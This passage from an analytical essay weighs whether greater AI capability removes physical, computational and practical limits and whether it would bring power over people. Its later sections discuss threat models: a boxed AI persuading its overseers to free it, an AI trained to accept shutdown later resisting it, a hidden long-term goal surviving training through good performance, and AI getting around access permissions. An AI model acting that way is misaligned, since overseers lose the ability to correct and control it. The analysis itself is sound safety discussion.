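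The two men disagree about how many bit erasures are equivalent to a synapse's work. At 70 erasures, computers could become a million times as efficient as brains, but at 70 million they could not improve on brains at all. Storing a bit reliably despite random heat takes roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum energy in a typical design, though physics doesn't require the computer to lose all that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell's case therefore rests mostly on engineering limits, which are weaker than laws of nature.

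Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A commenter on his essay replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million human brains. Landauer's limit is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stop near human ability. Cannell's argument is stronger against a sudden takeoff, because an AI that needs more hardware must wait for somebody to build it.

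Physicists might also be wrong about the laws. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would look for gaps in present knowledge and exploit any useful ones. But he adds that new physics can bring new restrictions, as when twentieth-century physicists discovered that nothing travels faster than light. He also thinks some loopholes are unlikely to exist. If time travel into the past were possible, for example, somebody in the future would probably have used it, and we see no time travellers.

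### What a proof rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If somebody wrote such a program, somebody else could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the first programmer is, so it applies to a superintelligence as well.

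Turing's theorem rules out a method that can determine whether any given program stops, but engineers often prove that particular programs do. Similarly, no single program can compute the whole sequence of Busy Beaver numbers, yet in 2024 an online group proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. This is the largest number of steps that any program of a certain very simple kind, with five internal states, can take before stopping. Yudkowsky thinks that even a civilisation spanning a galaxy probably couldn't get very far along the sequence, but he calls such limits "not very limiting" because inventing powerful technology doesn't require computing these numbers.

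The same kind of proof also shows that people who oversee AI can have no general procedure for telling whether any given program will ever do something dangerous. But overseers can still restrict themselves to kinds of programs they know how to check.

Other theorems set a minimum amount of work. Sorting a million items by comparing two at a time takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because there are 1,000,000! possible orders and each comparison at best halves the number that remain. But if the items are people's ages in whole years, a clerk can put each one in a numbered box without comparing any. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover this method. A more capable system could be very good at finding such methods.

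In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that nobody can break a one-time pad, in which sender and receiver share a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. An intercepted text of ten letters could decode to any ten-letter message, depending on the key, and the text gives no evidence about which message is the right one. Even a superintelligence couldn't work out the message from the text alone, though it could read the message if somebody left the key on a computer it had access to.

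### Beliefs about what is hard

One-time pads are impractical for most purposes, so ordinary encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard. Trying every possible key is hopeless if the key is long enough. By Landauer's minimum, an ordinary computer at room temperature would use more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime just to count through all the 256-bit keys. But nobody has proved that an attacker has to try them all, and someone who finds a pattern in the underlying problem can skip most of the work.

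In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found such a shortcut in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so if an attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the strength reduces it to 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

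People had broken promising candidates before. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, which had reached a late round of the same US agency's search for new standards, with an attack that ran in about an hour on a single processor core. Finding such a weakness doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but AI makes the search faster and cheaper. HAWK was easy to withdraw because nobody had deployed it, whereas replacing a signature method already built into millions of devices can take years.

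A more capable system can also discover limits. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of restrictions, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which dates from 1947, searches for such a corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

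The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed to walk between any two corners of a shape never grows faster than some fixed power, such as the square or the cube, of the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved this, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the disproof. On some shapes, every walk between certain corners is very long, so no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast from every starting point. Mathematicians had hoped that this limit didn't exist.

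The other result removed a presumed limit by providing an efficient method for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades without knowing whether one existed.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum-computer attack on certain lattices with a repeating structure.

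That attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size but more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a cubic method takes a billion steps, a typical quasi-polynomial one (n raised to the power log₂ n) takes about 10³⁰, and an exponential one that doubles with each unit of size takes about 10³⁰¹. These numbers illustrate the types of growth and are not estimates for the new attack.

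A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. Their security is still unproven, but they have now withstood a stronger test than before.

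News about AI and mathematics tends to cover the limits that AI has overcome, but *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, before the company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent, in October. A longer attempt or a later model might solve others, so this share is weak evidence of how many are truly hard. As of late November, no one had proved or disproved the common belief that many scheduling and routing problems have no fast solution.

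### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start become large ones later. Suppose the error in a forecast begins at size e and doubles every D days, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E. It is then useful for

D × log₂(E/e) days

If D is 1.5 days and the forecaster can tolerate an error a hundred times the initial one, the forecast lasts about 10 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend it to 15 days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it to 25. Each tenfold improvement adds the same five days, so even a very large gain in accuracy extends the forecast only modestly. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, also found that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts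 by up to five days.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that errors can grow faster at smaller scales. An unnoticed gust can change a thundercloud within minutes or hours, while a misplaced storm takes days to change the weather over a continent. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems of half a certain size to those of the full size, and each earlier doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one after it. That ratio follows from a standard theory of turbulence. Measuring everything down to one thirty-second of the full size then allows a forecast of about 12.2 days. Measuring at every scale, however small, extends it to only 13.5 days, because the ever shorter steps have a finite sum. If the atmosphere works this way, better measurement cannot extend the forecast any further.

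For decades meteorologists have put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks, but this limit has not been proved mathematically. In *Exploring the origin of the two-week predictability limit*, Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) traced it to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They call the limit a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's Law.

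*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 to make GraphCast's output match the weather that followed as closely as possible. With these adjustments, the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts still had some skill after more than 30 days.

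Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions. The forecasts show what GraphCast could do with nearly ideal ones. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, with the largest reduction at four days. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the weather measurements, they should have helped both models about equally.

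A more basic objection is that AI weather models may not reproduce chaos properly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) started Pangu-Weather from slightly different conditions and compared it with a model based on physical equations. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved much alike. When the differences were tiny, errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable without limit. If GraphCast has the same fault, its 30 days of skill may partly come from errors growing more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere. The 2025 test is a good reason to doubt that the limit is exactly two weeks, but it doesn't show that AI can escape the limits chaos places on forecasts.

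Forecasters can also predict something less specific, such as the average weather over two weeks, further ahead than they can predict the weather on a single day. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) used AI to make many slightly different forecasts of average weather over one or two weeks, four to six weeks ahead. These forecasts did slightly better than assuming average weather for the time of year, and nearly as well as those of the leading forecasting centres.

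AI has improved real weather forecasts at ranges well within the two-week limit. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind hurricane model, published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the official US forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. An extra day's warning may save many lives, but it is a modest extension of the kind that the formula for chaos leads us to expect.

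### Ten years for one drug

Experiments take time even when nobody is short of ideas. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how much of that time AI has saved so far:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| From choosing a target in the body to a candidate drug | About 18 months, ending in February 2021 |
| First dose in a healthy volunteer | November 2021 |
| First trial of the drug's effects in patients | 2023 to 2024 |
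| First patient in the final, phase 3 trial | 9 September 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

The first trial in patients had 71 participants, who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial was needed to confirm the result. The approval dates come from Insilico's announcement *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). In it, the lead investigator expects the remaining steps to take three to four years.

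Rentosertib will take ten or eleven years to reach patients, and finding the drug took a year and a half of that. Even if AI had designed it in an afternoon, patients would still have to wait until about 2028 or 2029.

However, biology accounts for only part of the delay. The main trials of existing drugs for this disease treated patients for a year. With the 12 weeks of the earlier trial and a few weeks of safety tests, the total is still under two years. Recruiting patients, raising money, making the drug, analysing results and getting permission take up most of the rest. Nearly two years passed between the announcement of the first patient results in November 2024 and the start of the final trial. A more capable system could help shorten many of these steps, although some depend on other people's consent.

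The Covid-19 vaccines show how far people can shorten the schedule without superhuman AI. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Companies ran stages of testing side by side and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The epidemic also sped up the trials, because enough participants caught the virus within months to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups. Trials for a slow disease can't produce results that quickly. A side effect that appears after three years of treatment takes three years to observe, unless somebody finds a reliable earlier sign of it.

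### Chips and buildings

Building the hardware for AI also takes time. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. An advanced chip then takes about three months to go through the factory. Data centres can be much quicker to build. Elon Musk's xAI says it set up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory in Memphis and chips that another company had already made.

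Yudkowsky doesn't think these delays would stop a takeoff, because an AI would prefer the investments that bring the quickest returns. He compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by a factor of only 1.001 in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting the hourly gains, the second investment grows about 6,300-fold in a year. On this view, an AI would first improve its code and use existing computers, and would build factories only after the faster options ran out.

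The example assumes that the hourly gains continue. If they stop after a month, they have only about doubled the original investment, and the factory is the better investment. Construction time therefore matters most if software improvements run out early or if research needs many more chips for experiments. It is also another reason to expect the minimum generation time that Ord describes, at least for rounds of improvement that require new hardware.

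### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered what would happen if AI ability were plentiful and everything else stayed scarce. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He rejects the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, and lists five factors that would hold them back:

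- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
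- Physical laws, including the speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit.

Amodei expects many of these factors to weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or redesign trials to need fewer patients. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

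Yudkowsky argues that faster thinkers would speed up much of science before instruments became the bottleneck. He points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than time on the equipment. Telescopes and particle accelerators are exceptions, because astronomers and physicists book every minute. Once instruments did become the bottleneck, faster thinkers might have to wait a long time for better ones.

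Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't need each other's results. If a project takes a hundred month-long experiments and none depends on another, a hundred laboratories can finish it in a month. If each depends on the one before, the project takes more than eight years however many laboratories there are. If the experiments fall into ten rounds of ten, and each round depends on the one before, it takes at least ten months. A more capable system could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, or replace some experiments with simulations. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build it, which often comes from earlier experiments.

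Protein folding is a partial test of how quickly a purely intellectual advance leads to physical technology. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that if AI could predict a protein's shape by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that build things atom by atom) was likely to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but six years later no such nanotechnology exists, so solving what looked like the main obstacle left many others. The test is only partial because AlphaFold isn't a superintelligence and it learned from many thousands of protein shapes that people had measured in laboratories.

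Some of the missing data may also be slow to collect. An AI system can write many more programming exercises of its own, but someone has to run a particular factory machine to find out how it jams. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes three shortages: too little data of a familiar kind, data of too low a quality, and no data at all on some skill, such as operating factory machines. It concludes that these shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

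Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His timescale is years even though he has an obvious interest in presenting AI's abilities favorably. In Yudkowsky's much faster scenario, an AI sends designs to laboratories that return finished molecules within 72 hours. That wait would feel like more than 8,000 years to a mind a million times as fast as ours, but thinking faster wouldn't shorten it, and each failed design would add another three days. A takeoff that depends on new physical technology is therefore very unlikely to take minutes, but these delays alone don't rule out weeks. They also don't slow what an AI system can do with existing computers and networks.

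| Constraint | Does greater capability remove it? | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy to erase a bit | No, but it leaves room far above human ability | Today's computers run well above the minimum |
| Proved theorems | No, though a different method may avoid the need for what they forbid | Turing's and Shannon's results still hold |
| Unproved beliefs about hard problems | Yes, if the belief is false | HAWK fell, and linear programming proved easier than feared; ML-KEM and ML-DSA still stand |
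| Growth of errors in the weather | No, but better models and measurements extend forecasts | About one extra day for hurricanes; 30 days only with hindsight |
| Time to test a drug | Partly | About 18 months to find rentosertib, and eight or nine years from then to expected approval |
| Time to build factories and data centres | Partly | More than three years for a chip factory, 122 days for a data centre |
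| Missing data | Partly, if better experiments or simulations can supply it | AlphaFold succeeded after people had measured many thousands of proteins |

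## Whether greater capability brings greater power: arguments and a simulation

Slow laboratories and factories do little to hold back an AI system that works entirely on existing computers and networks. The fourth step of the old-rules argument is that people would lose control of such a system. Many writers treat this step as a consequence of the third, reasoning that if a machine can overcome limits that people thought were fixed, it can also overcome its operators.

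This reasoning treats "the system could do X if it had the access X requires" as if it meant "the system can do X". An argument from capability to loss of control also needs the premises that the system has the access or can get it, that its goals lead it to act against people's wishes, and that nobody stops it in time. The best-known arguments supply some of these premises and assume the rest.

### Vinge's prisoner

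Vinge argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman machine is impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would feel like less than three minutes to the masters. Over several years, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

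The example is persuasive because the masters want the advice. A machine whose output nobody reads is secure but useless, so any useful confinement leaves a channel through which the machine can influence people.

Speed helps the prisoner less than it might seem, because the prisoner can learn about its masters only as fast as they reply. If they take an hour to read a message and respond, the prisoner waits 114 years for each answer. It can spend that time planning, but after a hundred exchanges it has only a hundred answers. Vinge also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters can't tell what its advice will do. Masters who accepted only answers they could check, such as mathematical proofs, would be harder to fool.

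Some critics, including the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. Their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compares persuasion through intelligence to talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But most adults get the toy, usually by offering something better. The prisoner's advice works the same way, by giving the masters something they want.

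A better reply, from Hendrik Luuk (2026) in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is that persuading one of the masters achieves little if that person can't grant decisive access alone. Suppose two people must separately approve a change, each using a physical key. One brilliant conversation then isn't enough, even for an AI more persuasive than anyone alive.

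Vinge objected to a similar kind of restriction, rules built into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition among people would then favour the more dangerous model. Luuk similarly concedes that approvals take time and that companies have commercial reasons to weaken them. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the machine being superhuman, since people also remove inconvenient safeguards from ordinary machines.

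The prisoner is also only a human-like mind running fast, which Vinge called "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight, and he thought we could best guess at the future by considering better minds rather than faster ones. The prisoner example can't show what a better mind would do, because the reader has to imagine being the prisoner.

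### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. He thought a fast takeoff would make one AI project more likely to gain such a lead over the others. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival has 64 times the rival's capability if capability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times if it doubles every year.

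The argument therefore relies on very fast growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person is poorly supported. A forum *Summary* of his paper gives five reasons for doubt. One is that long, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, which deserves very little credence without excellent evidence. The others are the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits on hardware, and the modest gains in intelligence that large increases in computing power have brought.

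Harder problems don't guarantee a slowdown, because in the growth models the number of AI researchers can grow faster than the difficulty. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is some of the evidence Thorstad asked for, though it falls far short of showing that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His criticism is about whether AI will become that intelligent, and doesn't address whether such an AI would gain power.

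Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they say that in a conflict, such an AI would face people who have their own AI systems for short-term tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can judge separately, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They argue that loss of control would require more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. In several important fields, such AIs would have to be the only powerful ones, so that people using short-term AI fell hopelessly behind.

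Barak and Edelman doubt this because they think intelligence brings diminishing returns over long horizons. A better forecaster does much better than a simple rule at predicting next week, but hardly any better at predicting events many years away, for the same reason that weather forecasts become unreliable beyond a certain range. They expect an AI engineer to outperform a human engineer easily, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

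They support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations:

| Occupation (men) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | about 1.2 |
| Economists | about 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | about 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | about 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | about 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | about 0.4 |

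Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence were the key to leadership, large companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the table shows that leaders of large companies score about twice as far above the mean as leaders of small ones, which suggests that intelligence helps somewhat. Medical schools select students by their grades, while boards and voters also look for other qualities. The scores also come from ordinary humans, so they are a weak guide to minds far outside that range.

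A planner may also not need to predict very far ahead. A sailor can't forecast next week's wind but can still reach port by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. Similarly, if an AI reacted faster than its opponents, it could pursue a distant goal through a series of short tasks. Hacking is one of the short tasks at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They answer that people could use AI to write software with mathematical proofs of its security, but that would help only where people had replaced the old software before an attack.

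Bostrom's argument also needs a premise about goals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that a superintelligent AI would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain governments. That may be so, but a large technical lead doesn't establish what an AI wants or how it makes decisions.

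### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to supply the missing premise about goals. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so produced hunger and a liking for sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

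Soares thinks abilities and goals behave differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. An AI that learns to plan in a video game and one that learns to plan a chemical synthesis pick up some of the same skills. He compares these skills to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But the same planning skill works for almost any goal, so he thinks nothing comparable pulls the system towards the goals its makers intended.

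Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games to let certain characters remove it from play. The training works, and the company concludes that the AI will accept being shut down. Later the AI becomes capable enough to understand that it can't achieve much after a shutdown, whatever its goal is. Its trained habit now conflicts with its plans, and Soares expects it to follow the plans.

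The argument doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Soares says that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. But the AI must become able to threaten the whole world "more-or-less singlehandedly", by mastering fields like physics and bioengineering. Some people object that by then a state or other large actor would have a slightly weaker AI that could hold it in check. Soares answers by pointing to the sharp break between humans and other animals, as Yudkowsky also did in arguing against Christiano.

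Even if Soares is right about goals, a sharp left turn removes only the AI's trained willingness to obey. Other restrictions, such as the lack of a network connection, remain in place at first. For people to lose control, the AI must then find a way around those restrictions or already have enough access to do great harm.

Barak and Edelman dispute the claim about goals too. They argue that training a system on short tasks makes it good at those tasks but doesn't particularly encourage it to develop plans that span years. A language model trained to predict one word at a time could in principle score very well over a long text by writing "blah" repeatedly, since after ten repetitions the next "blah" is almost certain. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

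A critical comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay describes how a long-term goal could survive such training. An AI that happened to acquire one would have reason to do well on every short task, because bad results would lead the training process to change its goal. Good performance would therefore be no evidence that the goal was absent. The premise about training has also weakened since 2022. Companies now use reinforcement learning on much longer tasks than predicting a word, although these are still far shorter than the plans Barak and Edelman have in mind.

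Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He expects AI systems to behave better and better on tests before the turn, so good results don't reassure him. He says he might change his mind if AI passed some thresholds of ability without the turn happening, but he doesn't specify them. Since he wrote, AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, and their operators can still switch them off. This is only weak evidence against his view, because companies train their models heavily on mathematics and his prediction is about abilities that spread far beyond the training.

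### Power as something a system has in its surroundings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the inference from intelligence to power. In their 2025 essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and replace it with two others, capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Narayanan has said that power depends on the environment as well as the system, and "that environment is something that we control" (Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

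In a later guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. For example, a system that makes its own code ten times faster still has the same account permissions. This is why they hardly discuss recursive self-improvement, which their opponents consider central.

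They offer separate arguments about the economy and safety, and note that a reader can accept either one alone. The economic argument is that organisations adopt technology slowly. For example, American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

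The distinction matters because slow adoption does not protect against an AI that acts without permission. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI system for its wards, but an AI that breaks into the hospital's network doesn't need that approval. Only the safety argument applies to that case, and it depends on restrictions that people have to build and maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, and they describe their view as partly a prescription. If an AI can gain access that nobody meant to give it, people alone no longer control the environment.

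Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that people can use AI too.

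The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. Not all the questions in these contests are geopolitical, but the gap closed so quickly that it is evidence against the idea that human teams forecast almost as well as anyone can.

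Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. That looks overconfident given that Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research work a year later. Faster self-improvement wouldn't refute their point about permissions, but it would give AI systems more ways to get around those permissions.

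### Intelligence, knowledge and access

Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, makes the separation more precise and tests part of it with a simulation. He distinguishes three things:

- Intelligence is how well a system picks hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget.
- Knowledge is the set of relevant facts the system can reach without doing new experiments or gaining new permissions.
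- Access has the same meaning as before, though Luuk calls it "control".

Luuk argues that Archimedes, though brilliant, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Access can matter more than intelligence or knowledge. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited an army, a budget and a police force.

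Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and access (C) from 0 to 1 and writes a system's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C

The terms stand for new discoveries put to use, known methods put to use, and raw access. Their sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), so the effect is zero without access, and doubling access always doubles it. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the effect by at most half, even with perfect knowledge. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a measured law, and it should be treated only as that. Using it assumes from the start that access matters more than intelligence.

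His chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, with "fast" meaning minutes to a couple of weeks, is more useful:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it acquires that knowledge fast.
3. It turns the knowledge into enough access for a catastrophe, also fast.
4. The knowledge and access together make it able to cause one reliably.
5. It uses that ability harmfully and fast.

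If all of these hold, a fast catastrophe follows. One could also happen in other ways, such as through an accident in an experiment. The list still helps show where people disagree. Vinge's prisoner is an argument about access, Soares's left turn is mostly about what the system does with its abilities, and Thorstad doubts that the superintelligent system will arrive as predicted.

### How much faster the more intelligent agent finds things

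In Luuk's simulation, an agent looks through a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. Its intelligence is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the pool is productive, the chance that its next pick succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

The more intelligent agent's advantage is its chance of success divided by the other agent's:

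M = (β_high + (1 − β_high) × r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low) × r)

Suppose a superintelligent agent has a skill of 0.9, an ordinary agent has a skill of 0.1, and a tenth of the hypotheses in the pool are productive. The superintelligent agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the ordinary agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The superintelligent agent therefore finds its next success about 4.8 times as fast (0.91 / 0.19).

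If every hypothesis is productive, both agents always succeed and M is 1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks succeed less often and M approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, which it can't exceed however hard the problem is. Even a perfect agent, with a skill of 1, could be at most ten times as fast as the ordinary one.

### Six scenarios

Luuk ran this search 100 times in each of six scenarios. Each scenario had 100 real hypotheses, some of which the agent could test only after confirming others. In five scenarios he added dead ends that could never succeed. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, one digital and one physical, ten hypotheses that many others depended on also needed authorisation. Testing these took 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

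| Scenario | Known at the start | Dead ends per real hypothesis | Time, skill 0.1 | Time, skill 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
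| Physical, with authorisation | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times, just under the ceiling of 9. It was small when the remaining work was easy, because the ordinary agent also finished quickly. Adding dead ends raised the advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent slowed down much more, while the superintelligent agent slowed only slightly, from 12 units to about 13.

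A perfect agent took 902 units in the physical scenario without authorisation and 9.4 in the digital one. On average, agents had to confirm about ten hypotheses to finish. The perfect agent wasted almost no tests, so its total was close to the number of necessary tests multiplied by the length of each, and greater intelligence could not reduce it further.

Luuk's "fast-takeoff dilemma" is that intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is difficult, but in the physical world difficult searches usually need slow tests. He accepts that the dilemma doesn't hold in purely digital settings, where tests can be fast even when the search is difficult.

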